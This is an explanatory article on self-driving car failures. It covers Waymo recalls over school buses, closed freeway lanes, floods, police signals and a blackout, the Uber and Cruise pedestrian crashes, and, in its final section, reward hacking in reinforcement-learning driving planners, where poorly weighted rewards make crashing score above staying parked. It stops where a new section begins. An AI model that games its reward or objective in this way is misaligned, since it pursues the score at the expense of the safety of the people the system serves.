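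This failure differed from the one in the recall. As far as the NTSB's preliminary account shows, the taxi had stopped correctly and was not making way for anyone. A person failed to recognise the signals and gave the taxi the wrong answer, which it acted on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the taxi. Drivers evidently break this law often, but a careful driver would have waited.

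On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not publicly known, that the query is not a finding against the company, and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

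"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the time since then includes most of a school year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next seven months of school. Then 60% came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 10 to about 4. That would be an improvement, but not what parents would expect from a remedy. The Austin case also shows that at least one later violation had another cause, so the fix may have corrected the priority. The months without citations are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a taxi gets a ticket only if somebody records the violation.

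### Closed lanes on the freeway

In April and May 2026, Waymo taxis drove into construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the company's account. More taxis entered closed lanes that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises filing 26E086, which covers those cases.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Cause reported |
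|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Six incidents of driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Failure to recognise the signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |
| 1 October to 6 November | Not reported | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Not reported |
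| 9 November | Probably US Route 101 near Burlingame, California | Three more incidents | Not reported |

The Phoenix cases were failures of recognition. If a car does not recognise a closure sign, its planner treats the ramp as open and no rules conflict, so changing the ranking of the rules would not help. Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time and improved how its fleet learns about planned closures and responds to them.

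The Bay Area cases were less clear. Waymo blamed the ADS for "inappropriately prioritizing" staying clear of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo did not name the other hazards in the filing, or state how many of the seven cars had each problem. Some cars may have recognised the closure and driven in anyway because they prioritised avoiding another hazard.

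In an invented example, a truck drifts towards the taxi's lane, and on the other side there is an empty lane behind a row of cones. If the planner penalises being close to the truck more than entering a closed lane, the taxi steers between the cones. A human driver would usually brake and drop back, because they know why the lane is empty and that there may be people on foot further along it. If the truck left no other way out, the driver might still swerve into the closed lane, but would then slow right down and look for a way back.

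Waymo's taxis drove fast in the construction zones. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) quotes a passenger on Highway 101 that May who said his taxi "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". It is unclear whether his taxi was one of the seven cars in the filing. A car that does not recognise a construction zone may speed up because the lane ahead is empty.

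The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating them on 16 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also improves how the car responds to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction and to let remote assistance staff do more if a car enters a construction zone. The taxis began returning to the freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June the whole driverless fleet had the update.

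The eleven incidents that followed in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, according to Waymo. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, banned the company's taxis from freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones with workers in them. The DMV also cited a taxi that apparently tried to get past a police traffic break, and noted that all this happened after the measures taken in response to the May incidents.

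The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then took its taxis off freeways throughout the country, although the order applied only in California. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To get the ban lifted, it has to prove to the DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and respond to them properly. (Potter dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November. KQED's account and the filing that Rivers summarises both point to the following week.)

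The public evidence does not show whether the June update failed to correct the priority. Waymo has attributed the autumn incidents only to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. The old ranking may still have applied in some situations. Or the cars may have failed to recognise a type of closure they had not encountered before, in which case the ranking played no part. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's ADS, while the June recall covered only the fifth, which makes a single shared cause a little less certain but does not rule it out.

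The DMV had good reason to treat the incidents as one pattern, because the danger to a road worker is the same whatever the cause. Engineers, however, need to know whether a car failed to recognise a closed lane or recognised it and entered anyway, because the first failure calls for better recognition and the second for a better ranking of the rules. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy. Until it has one, it is keeping its driverless taxis off the freeways, although it continues to test there with trained staff behind the wheel.

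### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its automated driving system detected the water and classed it as possibly too deep to cross, but the taxi only slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

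The car at least partly recognised the water here, but it responded wrongly. Slowing down is right for a shallow sheet of water, because tyres grip better at low speed, but it does not help if the water is deep enough to stall the car or carry it away. A human driver usually cannot judge the depth of muddy water either, but can get some idea from a disappearing kerb or from other cars turning round. A driver who is still unsure stops, because a few minutes' delay is better than risking a death.

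The filing does not explain why the taxi kept going. The cause may have been a wrong priority. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because the next driver may not expect it, and the planner might have ranked that danger above the uncertain depth of the water. The cause could equally have been a missing exception, if the planner had a response for "water on the road" but none for "water that may be too deep". The limitation to faster roads fits the first explanation slightly better, but this is a guess.

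Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. All affected cars were under these restrictions by the end of the same day, but the remedy did not change how a car responds to deep water. NHTSA accepted it as a temporary measure and told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

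Waymo responded to the autumn freeway incidents in a similar way. Removing a car from a situation is quick, and nobody needs to know why the car behaved badly. But the service then works in fewer places, and the protection depends on how well the company can predict where the situation will arise, which is difficult when a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day.

(Waymo's other recall of 2025 came in May and covered 1,212 vehicles. It concerned software from before a release of 7 November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), so it predates the cases here.)

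### An officer who disappears from view

Police officers can overrule traffic lights and signs. When an officer at an intersection holds up a hand, drivers stop even if the light is green. A self-driving car's planner therefore has to rank the officer's instructions above almost all others while the officer is in charge. The difficult part is deciding when the officer is no longer in charge.

Waymo filed a recall over this problem on 19 November 2026, the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes. It did so after a collision involving a taxi that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the taxi had probably stopped as instructed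 and then started moving again. This recall also appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November.

A human driver knows that an officer hidden by a passing truck is still there and that the officer's order still stands. The driver would also notice that the other cars are still waiting and that cross traffic is still coming.

A planner can easily lack this knowledge if it works from the current scene alone. The Waterloo engine receives a fresh list of features each time it makes a decision. Suppose that list included "officer signals stop", with a rule to obey the signal. While the officer is visible, the car waits. When a truck drives between them, the feature becomes undefined and the rule no longer applies. Only the traffic light's instruction remains, and if the light is green, the car goes. The rules correctly ranked the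 officer above the light, but the planner kept no record of the officer. Waymo's system surely tracks people in a more sophisticated way, and no published account explains what went wrong in it.

A car that stores the officer's order also needs a rule for when to discard it. If it keeps the order for only three seconds, a long truck will take longer than that to pass. If it keeps the order until the officer gives a new signal, it may wait forever after the officer leaves. A fixed time somewhere in between would usually work, but would have the same weakness as Apollo's 0.4 m margin. A better rule would have the car look for signs that the officer has stopped directing traffic, such as drivers from all sides following the lights again.

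An officer's authority over the car also has limits. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, in which case obeying could cause a crash. Hogan also asks what it should do if an officer's detour leads to a highway that the car may not use. The officer's instruction then conflicts with a limit set by the company or the DMV. A planner that treats the limit as absolute would refuse the detour, but a human driver would take it, since a ban on using the highway for taxi rides was hardly meant to keep a car at the scene of an accident.

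### Trying to pass a police traffic break

In a traffic break, the police give an order by the way they drive, which is less explicit than a hand signal. In California, according to Hogan, a patrol car enters the freeway, turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, forcing the traffic behind it to slow down. This leaves an empty stretch of road ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with an accident.

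In early November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. A driverless Waymo taxi came up behind it. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a video in which the taxi edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates before officers close the gap. It then went back into line with everyone else. According to Rivers, it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. (Potter gives the date as 6 November. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, puts the incident on 10 November, which agrees better with Rivers.)

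Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. Seeing a patrol car swerve with its lights on was enough. A driver infers that the police are swerving deliberately, want nobody to pass, and probably have a reason further up the road. A gap between the patrol cars does not change that inference. A planner that considers only whether there is room may treat the same gap as a chance to overtake a slow vehicle.

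Passing would have defeated the purpose of the manoeuvre, because people working on the road ahead rely on it being empty and may be on foot with their backs to the traffic. Hogan thinks a Waymo would probably have avoided hitting anyone, but considers even a small chance of hitting someone unacceptable.

No public document explains why the taxi tried to get past. It may not have recognised the patrol cars as police vehicles, it may have had no rule for police who block a road while moving, or it may have ranked such a rule too low. The June update had already improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes that improvement only for situations where the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If that description is complete, the update did not cover a taxi behind a patrol car on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

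### Were the priorities coded or learned?

Waymo's filings do not show whether the behavior came from a written rule, a weight in a cost function or training data. In the school bus report, the company describes "features" it designed and writes that the automated driving system "reasoned that it should proceed". An engineer could have written a rule with that effect, or set the weights so that blocking a bus was penalized more heavily than driving past its stop arm. A model could also have learned to make way for buses from examples of drivers doing so, and then done it in the wrong situation. The construction zone report refers to "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards, which is equally consistent with all three explanations.

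The structure of Waymo's system does not settle the question either, because the wrong priority could have been in the learned model that generates trajectories or in the layer that checks them. The filings describe what the remedies do, which is what a regulator most needs to know, but not which part the engineers changed.

Whether the ranking of rules is written in code or learned by a model affects how far anyone can trust a remedy. If it is written in code, an engineer can put "stay stopped for the school bus" above "clear the way" and check that the new order holds whenever the system recognises both conditions. If it is learned, the company can retrain the model or add a separate check to block the bad action, but it then has to rely largely on tests to find out whether the model behaves correctly at buses that differ from those in its training data. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo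 a letter asking it to explain the decisions behind each school bus incident and, where video was not enough, to supply further records from perception and planning. Those records could show whether the ranking that failed was coded or learned.

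## Why can a safeguard make an emergency worse?

Some of a self-driving car's rules apply when something has already gone wrong or when the software may be mistaken. Under such rules, a car checks that a danger is real before braking hard, gets out of traffic after a crash, and asks a person before crossing if a traffic light looks dark. These precautions are sensible, but between 2018 and 2025 cars from three companies followed them in situations the rules did not fit. One car hit a woman without braking for her, another dragged a woman along the street, and a fleet of taxis got in the way of firefighters.

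### A one-second wait before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away, and the system reported no faults.

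Uber's ADS used an object's label and tracking history (its past positions) to predict where it would go. The label could be vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and it usually came with a goal. For example, the system predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the system treated it as a new object and stopped using its earlier positions.

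The system changed the woman's label again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the same two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
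| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

All this time she was walking across the road. A line through her positions would have led in front of the car, but the system discarded those positions each time it gave her a new label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

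The correct label might not have been enough either. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people also cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

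The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a safeguard called action suppression then delayed braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS waited one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for a way round it. It did not alert the operator during that second.

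The purpose was to prevent false alarms. The system was still in development and sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though needless braking did not necessarily cause those crashes.

A second rule applied when the wait ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The ADS would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. So the car would brake promptly for a moderate danger but not for an extreme one.

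The car was about 22 m from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit her at about 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking immediately within its own limits. The improvement is small because the limit of 5 m/s³ let the braking build up only slowly. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph. Braking would also have given her slightly more time to get out of the way.

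The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Assuming ideal sensors, Volvo's system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

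According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Action suppression relied on someone watching the road, but people are very poor at watching for rare failures in a system that usually works. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier.

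Uber removed action suppression after the crash and let the system brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The new software kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and took into account that people might cross anywhere. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and went back to using two operators. In the company's simulation of the same crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

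### A taxi that pulled over with a woman underneath

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco after another car threw her into its lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

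The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman started to cross the street on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. Times in this table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk |
| −7.7 to −5.3 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane. It keeps accelerating because it predicts that she will be gone when it arrives |
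| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and from then on detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead. Braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the crash as a side impact |
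| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes it begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

During those last seven seconds it dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

The robotaxi moved off again to reach a minimal risk condition, the stopped state that a self-driving car is designed to reach after a crash or fault. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the vocabulary of automated driving. The aim is to reduce the risk of another crash, but as Koopman points out, the remaining risk need not be minimal. A car can be in this state whether it has stopped in a traffic lane or at the kerb. Cruise's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb. Pulling over is usually a good choice because a car that stays in the lane holds up traffic and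 may be hit again, but it was a terrible choice here because there was a person under the car.

The software put the crash in the wrong category for several reasons. It determined the type of crash from how it had been tracking nearby objects just before the impact. By then it was tracking the woman only intermittently, and the robotaxi's own body was blocking much of the lidar's view of her. A map error also contributed to the robotaxi's decision to move. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

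The robotaxi had braked because it identified something ahead as a possible person. After stopping, it acted only on the crash category. As with the police officer hidden by a truck, someone had disappeared from the sensors' view but could not have gone far.

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Even without knowing what the car had hit, the driver would have had good reason to get out and look.

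Nobody was in the robotaxi to check the scene, but remote assistance staff could have taken a first look. They connected within five seconds of the impact and saw and heard what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. It had waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman argues that a brief wait for the staff would have been justified, and that the car should not have moved until it was clear where everyone nearby was, including anyone who might be underneath.

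Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have wanted to get its cars out of the way quickly because San Francisco officials and the press had strongly criticised robotaxi companies for stranded cars that blocked traffic. This is speculation, but if it is right, the remedy for one kind of bad stop caused a much worse problem.

Another safeguard limited the harm. The woman's body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by stopping the car, although it never recognised the cause. Without this, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

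The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in early November. Koopman recommends reading both investigations as the most favourable account Cruise could give, since the company wanted to regain regulators' trust. That makes Exponent's statement about an attentive driver more convincing, because it did not help Cruise.

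### A whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers should treat an intersection with dark lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's taxis could do this too, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But sometimes a taxi first requested confirmation from remote assistance and waited at the intersection until it got an answer.

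Waymo had introduced this check when its fleet was far smaller. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistance staff answer questions that a car sends, and the ADS can use or reject their advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped car.

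The taxis coped for the first few hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that the first lights went dark at about noon and that requests to its staff rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm. The staff fell behind, and some taxis stayed at dark intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though some stops were not at dark lights and some were due to ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

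The remaining stops still caused serious trouble. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department said that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold.

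### Why one car can wait but a thousand cannot

When a single car requests help from the staff, it usually gets an answer quickly, and that answer may prevent it from driving through a red light that its cameras failed to detect. The staff can also serve many cars, because odd situations normally happen to different cars at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

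In an invented example, a city has 800 self-driving taxis and staff who can answer 20 requests for help a minute. On a normal day, each taxi asks for help once every 80 minutes of driving, so the staff get 10 requests a minute and can easily keep up. During a power cut, each taxi asks once every 20 minutes. That is still not often for any one taxi, but the fleet now sends 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the staff can answer, and the backlog grows.

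A waiting taxi does not send new requests, so the backlog eventually levels off. If N is the number of taxis, T the driving time between one taxi's requests in minutes, and c the number of answers the staff can give per minute, then the number of taxis left waiting is about

N − c × T

whenever this is more than zero. In the power cut it is 800 − 20 × 20 = 400. Half the fleet is standing still, and each request takes 20 minutes to answer. On the normal day, c × T is 1,600, which is more than the whole fleet, so no lasting backlog forms.

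Delays on real streets are worse than this formula predicts, because a stopped taxi creates new problems for the taxis behind it. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. Freeing them may require answering a particular car's request first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith has also seen companies sort and assign requests poorly, which can make delays grow even faster than a staff shortage would.

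The check was also least useful when the cars used it most. In another invented example, one traffic light in 1,000 is out of order on a normal day, and the cameras mistake one working light in 1,000 for a dark one. If a light looks dark, the probability that it really is dark is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 50%,

so it makes sense to ask. During a power cut, nine out of ten lights in the area are off, and the same calculation gives

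0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 99.99%.

A driver who had passed five dark intersections would not be surprised by the sixth. Waymo's cars did not have this context about the outage, so they kept sending queries that nearly always got the same answer.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars no longer need to request a check at dark lights there, the company's Chinmay Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also gets an alert when these requests suddenly increase. Marking the area solves the problem with the check, as long as someone removes the mark when the power returns. If the mark stays too long, a car may mistake a working red light for a dark one and cross without requesting a check.

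Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the blackout incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing, and Waymo could have suspended its service earlier. But the software also contributed by making a car wait at an intersection it could have crossed on its own.

### When the fallbacks depend on each other

Remote assistance and the minimal risk condition are each supposed to back up the other. If a Motional car meets something it cannot interpret, it stops and sends staff a proposed plan, according to the company's letter in a collection published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A staff member approves the plan or suggests another. If staff cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it. The car also stops if the connection fails.

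This works well for one car on a quiet street. In a citywide emergency, however, a car may stop because it has no answer and be unable to leave until it gets one, while the staff who would drive out to it are stuck in the same traffic. Smith raises the worse possibility that a power cut also takes down the wireless networks. The staff then couldn't help any of the cars, however many people were on duty.

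Smith has argued for years that the definition of the minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. A car can now satisfy it by stopping in a busy lane where a human driver would never stop. If a car waits there until remote assistance replies, Smith thinks it should arguably count as a car that still depends on a human to take over. A stricter standard would have to account for crashes like the one in San Francisco in 2023, when the robotaxi should have stayed in the lane. Pulling over and staying put can both be dangerous, and the better choice depends on what is around and underneath the car.

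### Do these safeguards prevent more harm than they cause?

Developers can reply that a safeguard's successes go unreported, such as the needless emergency stop that a car did not make, or the red light that it did not cross because a person warned it. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse in the city than human drivers do. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still in development, where false alarms are expected.

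This is a good argument for having safeguards, but a weaker one for the ones that failed. Waymo's figure describes its cars as a whole, so it does not show how much the check at dark lights contributed. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out harms such as a delayed ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that Waymo's cars reduce many of the risks of human driving but create others, such as disruption to emergency services.

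Each company could have made a change that kept the protection its designers wanted. Uber's car could have alerted the operator and braked moderately while it checked the hazard. Cruise's car could have waited a few seconds before pulling over. Waymo could have told its cars about the power cut.

The Uber case comes closest to a direct comparison, because the company gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing with improved software and at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this does not prove that the suppression period was unnecessary in March 2018.

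To judge whether the one-second wait was worthwhile, Uber would have needed to know how many false alarms the wait cancelled for each real emergency in which it delayed braking. If the ratio was 1,000 to one, the wait was worthwhile only if a needless emergency stop did, on average, more than a thousandth as much harm as braking a second late. Uber could have found the ratio in its logs and roughly estimated the relative harm from crash statistics. The balance also changes with speed, because a car travels 19 m in a second at 43 mph but only 11 m at 25 mph.

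To judge whether a robotaxi should pull over after a crash, it would help to know how often one moves while someone is on the ground nearby, and how often another driver hits one that stays in its lane. Both events are rare, so companies would probably have to pool their records. Even without those figures, it is hard to defend waiting only a twentieth of a second before pulling over when staff can connect within five seconds.

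The most useful figure for judging Waymo's check would be how often a person's answer changed what the car did. The check would justify a lot of congestion if one request in ten stopped a car from crossing at red, but it would probably do more harm than good during a power cut if only one in 100,000 did. The company would also need to publish how long each request waited, how long each car blocked a lane, and how many emergency vehicles it delayed.

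Companies have released little of this information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo declined to tell the San Francisco hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It had at first kept even the number of stops confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but published it three weeks later. That number is hard to interpret because the official definition covers stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without help, and Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help.

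Records of ordinary days would not be enough, because a check can work well for years and then fail when every car needs it at once. The next emergency may also be different. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's taxis got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The new instructions for dark traffic lights did not help with this problem. KQED reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has since called on regulators to consider whether the cars can perform reliably in extraordinary conditions as well as normal ones.

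Companies could test part of this without waiting for a disaster. On a quiet night, Waymo could send its staff several times the usual number of simulated requests and measure how long they take to answer. It could then work out how many cars it can safely keep on the road when all of them need help at once.

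## What does a car learn from a badly written reward?

Engineers can also train a planner by trial and error instead of writing its rules, a method called reinforcement learning. The planner drives in a simulator, and at every time step, often a tenth of a second, a reward function scores what just happened. It might add a point for progress and subtract ten for a collision. The total score for a trip is called its return. After many trips, the training algorithm adjusts the planner so that it more often chooses actions that led to high returns. This cycle repeats, sometimes for the equivalent of hundreds of years of driving.

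The algorithm learns only from the score. If an odd way of driving scores higher than good driving, successful training will produce the odd driving. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward function is hackable if raising its score can make the true result worse, and most reward functions in practical use are hackable to some degree.

### Points for good habits

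*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on driving systems trained this way. In 13 of them, the reward function scored both the results of driving and habits that usually go with good driving. Some subtracted points for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or not steering straight. One added points for overtaking.

Researchers speed up learning by adding small, frequent rewards for sensible habits, which they call reward shaping. An untrained planner almost never reaches the destination, so if it scored only for arriving, it would get no information about what to improve.

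But a driving habit is only right most of the time, so rewarding it has the same weakness as a rule without exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the 19 papers, a car in a racing game failed to take the best line through the bends, partly because the formula rewarded it for staying in the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues recommend scoring the results of the driving and letting the planner work out how to achieve them.

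### When crashing scores higher than parking

Knox and colleagues also tested whether the reward functions ranked outcomes sensibly. They could calculate returns for nine, in several cases only after asking the authors for missing details. They compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed scored higher.

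An invented 10 km trip shows how this happens. The car earns 1 point for each percent of the route, and a crash costs 10 points. If it crashes halfway, it has earned 50 points and loses 10, which leaves 40. Staying parked earns 0. With a crash penalty of 150 points, the order is right:

| Outcome | Return if a crash costs 10 | Return if a crash costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 100 | 100 |
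| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 40 | −100 |

Some real formulas were more lopsided than the invented one. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, awarded 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore cancelled out only 0.02 mm of progress.

Even a reward function with the right order can tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If p is the probability of a successful trip and G is the return, then at the indifference point

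G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

With the penalty of 150, this becomes

0 = 100p − 100(1 − p),

so p = 0.5. The car makes one successful trip for every trip that ends in a crash. That is 10 km plus the 5 km before the crash, or one crash per 15 km. In general, the distance per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip.

If a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 150 points per crash, any planner that crashes less often than once per 15 km scores higher by driving than by staying parked. The penalty has to be ten times the minimum acceptable number of kilometres per crash. To allow no more than one crash per 500,000 km, it would have to be 5 million points.

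None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest set the limit at one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for the drunk teenager. (That system was trained on very short drives, each through a single intersection or curve, so it may be fairer to describe the limit as one crash for every 25 successful drives. The racing game was also among the nine, and real safety standards do not apply to it.)

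These figures show how much crash risk is acceptable under a reward function, not how often the trained car crashes. A crash usually ends the trip, so the car loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. A planner that can reach the destination safely still scores highest by doing so. The low crash penalty matters most when the car must choose between a risky manoeuvre and waiting.

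### Driving in circles

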